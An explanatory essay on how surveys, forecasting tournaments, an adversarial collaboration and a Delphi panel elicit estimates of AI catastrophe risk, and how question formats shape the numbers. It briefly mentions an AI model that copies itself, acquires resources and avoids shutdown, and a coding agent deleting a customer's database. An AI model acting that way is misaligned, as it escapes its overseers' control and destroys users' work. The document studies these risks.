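- People drawn in by concern about AI risk do not explain the result. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.
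- Half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction.

Data on nonrespondents partly support Mitchell. Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of them and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher. Women and people from industry were also underrepresented. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

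So the 5% is probably not due to the sample. But Dietterich's point was mostly about the wording, which good sampling does not fix. One part of it can be checked against the data. Only the question with five outcomes told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and the three questions without that assumption got the same median or a higher one, so the assumption is not inflating the headline figure. The other part remains untested, because all four questions mention human extinction and the organisers did not randomly assign anyone to a version that left it out. The surveys therefore cannot show how much lower the estimates would be if respondents had to think of extinction for themselves.

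AI Impacts concedes that respondents who enter 5% may have permanent disempowerment in mind, or something else very bad, and that the surveys cannot show how much of the figure refers to everyone dying. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended asking the question, arguing that people ought to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. The answers can show that even if they are not accurate forecasts.

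### One in 15 million

The most extreme effect of an answer scale comes from members of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the existential risk tournament described in the next section and also surveyed college graduates. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when respondents gave odds in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000).

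The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The median odds imply that human extinction is 50 times less likely than the listed chance of being killed by lightning.

Two things changed between the versions, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered:

| | No rare events listed | Rare events listed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

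Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about whether the odds format alone would produce tiny estimates. One thought it would, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% on one scale and 1 in a million on the other. Another thought the list of rare events mattered more, and proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after reading that lightning kills 0.0003% of people. The other would answer in odds after reading only about common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the list matters more, the first group should give the smaller estimates.

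The institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views about these risks and superforecasters use probabilities all the time. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the change of format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000, far less than it lowered the public's, an estimate of 2% would become 1 in 500,000, which would still change the whole policy argument.

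The employee also said that few researchers had studied forecasts of low probabilities and that the institute had started a project on them. An organiser who wants a numerical estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe would need the project's results for experts, because the public survey cannot provide them.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that its respondents who answered 5% did not mean some tiny number. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them also meant a tiny probability. AI Impacts also knew of no replication of the odds result, and it argues that even if the effect is common, the lower numbers are not necessarily more reliable.

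The organisers also argue that people who have thought more about AI risk should have come across other small probabilities and lowered their estimates, but that they give higher ones. On the direct extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought little. This is fairly weak support, because people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it. One published figure is also hard to believe. It is that 71% of the people who had thought most gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while another table in the same paper gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more.

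The argument about whole numbers rules out rounding as an explanation, but a percentage scale could still pull low estimates upward.

### The pull of the default answer

People who are unsure how to divide 100% among several categories tend to shift their answers towards equal shares, which are $1/k$ each for $k$ categories. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this bias in 2005, in research on how analysts collect probabilities from experts.

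Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, puts it in a formula. If $p$ is what a person really believes, $d$ is the default and $w$ is the weight the person gives it, the reported probability is

$$r = (1-w)\,p + w\,d.$$

The experiments in the paper varied the default $d$ while paying participants in the same way for accurate answers. In one of them, 101 people estimated how likely they were to come first in a randomly chosen group of four. Some were asked only whether they would come first or not, so the default was 50%, and they said 38% on average. Others divided 100% among all four ranks, so the default was 25%, and they said 22% on average. The true average has to be 25%. Only a researcher who used the two-way question would conclude that people are very overconfident.

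The default changed by 25 points and the answer by 16, so under the formula the weight on the default was about $16/25 = 0.64$. Solving for $p$ gives about 17%, so the participants were, if anything, underconfident.

The other three experiments found smaller shifts in the same direction. They covered guesses about which urn a ball came from, bets on sports matches, and inflation forecasts by 2,477 people in a survey by the German central bank. In the inflation survey, respondents gave an average probability of 6% that inflation would be between −2% and 2% with the lower default, and 9% with the higher one. Zihlmann also reports that the beliefs recovered by working backwards predicted outcomes better than the original answers did.

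Even a slight pull toward a default answer can greatly inflate the estimate of a small risk. A yes/no question has a default of 50%. Suppose someone believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. If they give the default a weight of 10%, they will report about 5%, and if they give it a weight of 2%, they will report about 1%. The 5% answers in the AI Impacts surveys could therefore come from people who believe 5% or from people who believe the risk is close to zero but feel unsure, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

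The surveys allow a rough estimate of how strongly default answers pull responses. The question with five outcomes has a default of 20% and a mean answer of 9% for an extremely bad one. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment has a default of 50% and a mean of 16.2%. The first mean should be the higher one, since "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists. If the default explains the whole gap, its weight is $7.2/30 = 0.24$ and the underlying mean belief is about 5.5%. This calculation rests on the simplifying assumptions that the two questions describe the same event and that people lean on the default equally in both. The comparison also isn't randomised, because every respondent answered both questions. The calculation shows only that a plausible amount of pull could account for the gap and still leave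 a mean well above one in 15 million.

The 50% default explains less about dates. Suppose someone believes a milestone has a 30% chance of happening within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 40, but gives the default a quarter of the weight when answering. They would report 35%, 50% and 72.5%. The curve is flatter but still crosses 50% in the same year, so the pull toward 50% cannot by itself produce the gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

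It also doesn't explain the 1 in 15 million estimate. A question that asks for "1 in X" has no categories to divide 100% among, and X can be any number. The only figures respondents see are the odds of rare events, and people who have no idea how likely extinction is may start from those, just as they start from 50% on the percentage scale.

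## Written debate: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to do far more than respondents to the AI Impacts surveys. From June to October 2022, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, debate the forecasts in writing and revise them. The two groups disagreed especially strongly about AI, and most of that disagreement remained after months of debate.

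### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some summaries swap the two figures. The experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate change and 15 generalists who study long-run risks. Only 27 of the AI specialists answered the question about extinction caused by AI, so the "AI expert" median that people quote comes from a small group. 88 superforecasters and 44 experts from other fields also answered it.

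The experts and superforecasters differed in more than their knowledge of AI. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to do as much good as possible and has long taken AI risk seriously.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described other kinds of self-selection in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed out because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Both would make the two groups look closer together than they are.

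### Four stages and three kinds of payment

1. Participants forecast alone, before they could see anyone else's numbers.
2. The organisers put them in teams with people of their own type, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all fields. Team members discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts worked together, and asked for another revision.
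4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and participants could revise a last time.

At every stage, participants gave reasons as well as numbers, writing to each other under usernames on a web platform. The design resembled Delphi, except that participants argued directly instead of relying on an organiser's summary. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) uses the forecasts to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes and notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Together, they wrote more than five million words.

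Participants had 59 questions to debate. Everyone had to answer the ones about extinction and catastrophe, for several dates up to 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. The institute presumably counted each date separately to reach its figure of 172 questions. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

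The organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For questions that nobody could score in time, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues had tested this method on questions with known answers. To reward persuasive reasoning, the organisers also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

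Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other participants' median to be 2% earns the most by predicting 2%. That does no harm if people record their own beliefs separately. But one superforecaster understood the rule as scoring their own forecasts against the median of people they had not talked to. They worried that this would encourage groupthink and discourage the use of evidence that is hard to put into words, although they also thought the payments might have been too weak an incentive to matter.

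### The forecasts

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives median probabilities by 2100. In rows about a specific danger, "experts" means specialists in that danger, and in rows about any cause it means all the experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
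| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Karger argued that if experts inflated every small probability, they should have inflated their estimates of natural risks too, and they did not. The two groups agreed where they had a historical record to start from. Karger's inference is reasonable, but the agreement could also have come from a shared source. One superforecaster's starting figure for natural risks relied heavily on *The Precipice*, a well-known book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord.

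The background material for the AI extinction question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. Participants made their first forecasts privately, but these were not fully independent because everyone could start from the same list. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought that others had treated Ord's estimate of 10% as the most alarming answer a sensible person could give. The list's effect is unknown because participants were not randomly assigned to forecast with or without it. The percentage scale may also have affected the forecasts, given how far the odds format lowered the public's estimates.

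The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about AI's future capabilities than about their consequences. The experts' median forecast for the arrival of an advanced AI system, defined by a list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

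Different timelines explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of extinction risk. In a separate survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. That is still a third of what the AI experts estimated without any such assumption.

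### How far people moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few of even the most active participants changed their minds. A superforecaster who later reviewed the results found that the gap on AI risk narrowed somewhat because the experts' estimates fell. The superforecasters' estimates also fell during the debate, moving further from the experts' initial estimates.

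Dropout makes such comparisons hard to interpret. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 20%, and the two with the highest estimates leave before the last stage, the median falls from 3% to 2% even though nobody has changed their mind. A clean comparison would include only people who gave estimates at both the first and last stages.

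Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had answered the short-run questions early on for the organisers to measure convergence, and called this a flaw of the project. The experts' median forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment fell from $10 billion to $180 million during the debate, but this may reflect a change in who answered rather than persuasion. Only two AI specialists answered a closely related optional question, and with so few answers a median can swing when one person joins or leaves. If the experts were persuaded, they may have moved in the wrong direction. In 2024 Karger already expected both groups' forecasts for the cost of that year's largest experiment, $35 million from superforecasters and $65 million from experts, to prove too low.

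Some participants changed their minds. One expert believed they had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by pointing out considerations that were new to them and partly by correcting misreadings of the questions. One superforecaster raised their estimate of extinction from natural causes from 0.01% to 2% after learning that an alien invasion would count. Some estimates therefore changed because participants learned what a question meant, despite six months of work on the definitions.

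### Why the debate moved so few people

The organisers meant everyone to go through the same stages, and did not randomly assign any participants to forecast without discussion. The difference between first and last forecasts therefore mixes the effect of the debate with the effects of news, extra thought and dropout. The groups might also have drifted further apart without the debate. The explanations below come from participants' accounts and the organisers' analysis, and none of them rests on a randomised comparison.

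The written format may have made persuasion harder. One participant, who had often changed their mind in live conversation, could not recall ever doing so in a comment thread and wished for calls throughout the tournament. Another said that the interface spread new discussion over many pages and that people often accidentally hid their forecasts from teammates.

Usernames may have made it easier for participants to back down, as the inventors of the Delphi method intended. They may also have hidden participants' expertise, which would have made specialists' judgments less persuasive. One superforecaster did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the experts included well-published AI researchers. That person met only a small fraction of the participants, however, and may not have met any of those researchers.

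A third possible cause is the order of the teams. Participants spent the first discussion stage with people like themselves, and one of them wondered whether this had made the two camps stubborn. The superforecasters' drift towards lower estimates is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that they found each other's sceptical arguments convincing. Telling the two explanations apart would take an experiment in which some people start in mixed teams.

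Fatigue has better support. By the time the organisers merged the teams, participants had been working for months, and posting on the forum, which was required in the first team stage, had become optional. One participant thought the discussion had mostly run dry after a couple of weeks and that the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions. Another estimated that only a third of their group took part in the discussion. If the dropout rates apply to the full starting groups, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts were left at the end, so superforecasters would have written most of what the mixed teams read.

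Some answers were careless. Participants recalled others who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, or who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. A handful of answers like these has little effect on the published figures, which are medians, but using medians does not improve the quality of the debate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour a psychological explanation for why participants barely changed their forecasts. The lack of change would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners, but it is less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where events would never prove them wrong. In support, the paper points out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

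That pattern also has a more charitable explanation. For a superforecaster to move from 0.38% to 3%, the odds have to rise about eightfold. An argument justifies a change that large only if it is strong and new to the listener, and some participants had already heard the well-known arguments about AI risk. Two people who start far apart and then hear familiar arguments can reasonably stay far apart. Karger also noted that participants who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others. This suggests that many of them brought a general view of how fragile the world is, which a comment thread about AI is unlikely to change.

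The overestimation does affect how to read one of the tournament's results. Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction caused by AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Most participants gave low estimates, and people tend to assume that others think as they do, so a worried minority will do badly at predicting everyone else's forecasts, whether or not it is right about AI.

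### Scoring the short-run questions

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

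The two groups scored equally but made different mistakes. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a multiple-choice test across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
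|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate where change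 was fast and less accurate where it was slow, and the differences roughly cancelled out.

The scoring rule can also hide differences between forecasters. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, someone who gave the Olympiad result 2.3% scores 0.95 and someone who gave it 8.6% scores 0.84. The second forecaster thought the event nearly four times as likely, yet both scores are close to the worst possible. It would be fair to call the experts clearly better on AI, but the four outcomes are not independent tests, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models.

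The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, a gain far larger than any difference between the groups. Individuals did not beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

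The organisers had half expected to find no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made very similar short-run forecasts, so their accuracy scores would be similar too, even though they disagreed about 2100.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The blogger Scott Alexander offered another explanation for the lack of movement. Many participants may have been new to the arguments about AI extinction, and a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, may have been too little time to absorb them. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study that addressed this directly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly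 and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had written good reasons. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

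The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its economic output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is much worse than what the tournament called a catastrophe.

The work lasted eight weeks:

- The sceptics read a set of essays making the case for concern, and everyone gave a first forecast with reasons.
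- Participants debated on an online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when the tone turned hostile.
- Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates. The organisers moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls.
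- Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four into questions on which people spent about an hour.
- Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with outside specialists in AI risk.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this exercise, and the median concerned participant spent 31. It replaced much of the tournament's slow written exchange with live discussion, and focused on one disagreement instead of 59 questions.

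| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a tenth corrected a typing error. Three of the six concerned participants cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which was changing quickly just after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six clearly cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Over the eight weeks, news may have changed the concerned group's forecasts more than the sceptics' arguments did.

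Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence against Alexander's explanation, since both groups could summarise the other side's case well. Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have succeeded where 50 to 100 had failed. The study also weakens the idea that written exchange was the main obstacle in 2022, but cannot rule it out. It also had no comparison group, and the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so people nearer the middle might have moved more.

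*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) offers a rough comparison. Isch, Clark and Tetlock asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could run studies to test their disagreements, which forecasters cannot yet do for outcomes in 2100.

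When two groups stay this far apart, the pooled estimate depends almost entirely on the pooling rule. The average of the final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

### What would change their minds by 2030

The best crux the participants found was whether METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one.

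Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

A little probability explains why the figure is so low. Let a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe be $a$, which would become $a_1$ if the crux event happened and $a_0$ if it did not, and let $p_a$ be the probability that this forecaster gives the event. Consistency requires

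$$a = p_a a_1 + (1-p_a)\,a_0.$$

An observer who gives the event a probability $p$ expects the forecaster's later estimate to be

$$a + (p - p_a)(a_1 - a_0).$$

If both opponents and the observer agree on the chance of the event, so that $p_a = p$ for each of them, the last term is zero. Nobody's estimate should then move on average, and the expected gap cannot shrink. A question can narrow the expected gap only if people already disagree about the near future it asks about.

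Suppose a concerned forecaster gives the METR result a 20% chance and would put AI risk at 37% if it happened and 22% if it did not, which averages to 25% today. The sceptic gives the result a 1% chance and would put the risk at 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it did not. An observer who thinks the result has a 10% chance expects the concerned forecaster to end up at 23.5% and the sceptic at 0.19%. The gap between them shrinks from 24.9 percentage points to 23.3, or by about 6%. For it to shrink much more, the two sides would need to hold very different views of the next few years, and for the most part they did not.

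A crux can still be informative to an individual. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would occur. For example, a question with a 20% chance of a "yes" would be that informative to someone who puts the risk at 25% if a "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

But the two groups' best questions were mostly different. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of harm, such as AI systems seeking power, because they did not trust long chains of theoretical argument. Economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would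 change their minds.

### A longer horizon and a wider outcome

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half of the human population because of AI pursuing the wrong goals, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median probability that at least one of these would happen was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group.

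| Question | Sceptical median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI causes at least one of the wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The organisers changed both the horizon and the outcome between the top row and the bottom one, so the study cannot show exactly how much each contributed. In the middle row, which widened the outcome to include mass death but kept the year 2100, the groups were still a factor of 32 apart. The change in horizon probably accounts for much of the rest. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median sceptic expected AI to displace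 humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 journal article by the same team (abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page), covers two such studies. Neither group changed its long-term estimates, and the differences between them shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

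The answer scale may have helped the groups agree. Sceptics who had been working with fractions of a percent were now judging several separate outcomes over a thousand years, where the default answer probably influences estimates more. If the organisers added up these answers to get the totals, even a slight influence on each would add up too. A sceptic's 30% may therefore be less carefully considered than the same person's 0.12%, on which they had spent eight weeks. Still, many sceptics said during the project that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high.

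## A three-round Delphi study of AI risks with 272 experts

The participants in the tournament and the adversarial collaboration argued with each other directly. In late 2025, a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland used a format closer to the original Delphi method, with anonymous answers and three rounds separated by written feedback. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's mean estimate was a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The estimate was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks on the list.

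Superforecasters in the tournament gave a median of 2.13% for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Much of the gap between that figure and the Delphi estimates comes from different definitions of a catastrophe, and the elicitation format probably explains some of the rest.

### The panel and the questions

Panellists needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists university researchers, risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and government policymakers. The organisers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 40% or so of the panel presumably came through a public self-nomination form and the team's professional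 networks. Many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors, so readers can identify them but can't tell which answers they gave.

Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 rated AI's lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The table shows three of the ten kinds of harm that defined the levels.

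| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
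| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts. The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.

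That makes 38 numbers per risk. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks, so answering in full meant giving roughly 320 numbers, plus written reasons. Workloads like this are one cause of careless answers, though the paper doesn't report completion times.

Asking for a distribution does let an expert say that a risk will probably do little harm but might do an enormous amount.

### What happened between rounds

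The three rounds ran on web forms in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, other people's comments without names, and a summary of the comments that a language model had drafted. One published summary covered 12 comments about AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. One expert quoted its line that AI has no real goals and disagreed, writing that a coding agent that deletes a customer's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one.

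The main text describes feedback in both later rounds, but the supplement labels its example of severity feedback as from round 3 only. If panelists saw each other's severity estimates only once, the process behind the headline figures was closer to a two-round study.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds. This is a much higher completion rate than among the tournament's experts, although the Delphi task was also much shorter. The sample sizes reported for each risk match the counts for the full panel, which suggests that the final averages include earlier answers from some of the 58 experts who dropped out.

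The paper does not report how many people revised their answers, or how the means and the spread changed between the first and last rounds. Readers would need these figures to judge what the Delphi procedure added to a one-off survey. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could try to calculate the missing figures.

At least nine of the published comments mention a changed rating, and all nine appear to describe an increase. One expert raised the education sector's vulnerability to failures involving several interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's reasons. In the only one of the nine about severity, an expert raised their scores for competition between AI developers, reasoning that cutting corners on safety could lead to very serious accidents. The organisers chose which comments to publish for clarity and variety of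 reasoning, so the comments are poor evidence of which way the whole panel's ratings moved.

The web form also filled in each person's earlier answers at the start of a new round. This saved much typing, but an expert who reconsidered and kept an estimate looks the same in the data as one who clicked past the question. Dalkey's holdouts helped their groups because they tended to be more accurate. Pre-filled answers probably weaken the link between holding firm and accuracy, because some people will keep their estimates out of haste.

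### When the panel counted as agreeing

Saeri and colleagues declared consensus on an item when at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They applied this rule to the five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, but not to severity, because those answers were distributions. The 21.5% figure and the count of 18 risks were therefore not tested for consensus.

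The paper contains two other versions of the rule. The supplement requires only 50% of ratings to be on the median, and the chart captions mention only the 90% condition. Suppose 20 experts rate an actor's responsibility, and one gives a 2, four give a 3, eleven give a 4 and four give a 5. The median is 4, 95% of the ratings are within one point of it, and 55% are exactly on it. These ratings count as a consensus under the supplement and the captions but not under the main text.

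Experts agreed more at the extremes. Among the ratings of actors' vulnerability, 81% of the items with a median of 5 met the rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. The wording of the rule may explain part of this gap. A median of 5 means that more than half the experts gave a 5, so the item automatically meets the supplement's second condition, whereas a median of 3 can come from ratings scattered across the whole scale. But if the organisers used only the 90% condition, items with a median of 3 could meet the rule more easily, because ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count as close to 3, while only 4 and 5 count as close to 5. The gap would then understate the difference in agreement.

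The panel mostly agreed that AI users and members of the public are highly vulnerable, while the developers of general-purpose models and the governments and regulators who oversee them bear most of the responsibility. Some of the remaining disagreement was about what the questions meant. One expert rated regulators as minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, reasoning that judges are not responsible for crimes. Another thought that users are harmed by security attacks but not exposed to them. Both experts were responding to feedback, so some differences in interpretation remained after it.

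### The headline estimates

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The probabilities are means across the experts who rated each risk, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
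| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The confidence intervals describe how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. The interval for false information includes 10%, so a slightly different panel could have placed more or fewer than 18 risks above that level. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move risks across it.

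The 18 risks overlap heavily, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. Doing so with a 10% chance for each would give about an 85% probability of at least one catastrophe. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability and a weapons risk, and perhaps as a result of reckless competition or a failure of governance. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it causes so many other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a very low score because its consequences belonged under other headings. The first expert's approach counts the same disaster under several risks.

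The paper's authors make the same point about overlap, and did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would occur.

### How the design could have raised the estimates

The organisers did not report randomly assigning experts to different versions of the questions, so the effects below are inferences.

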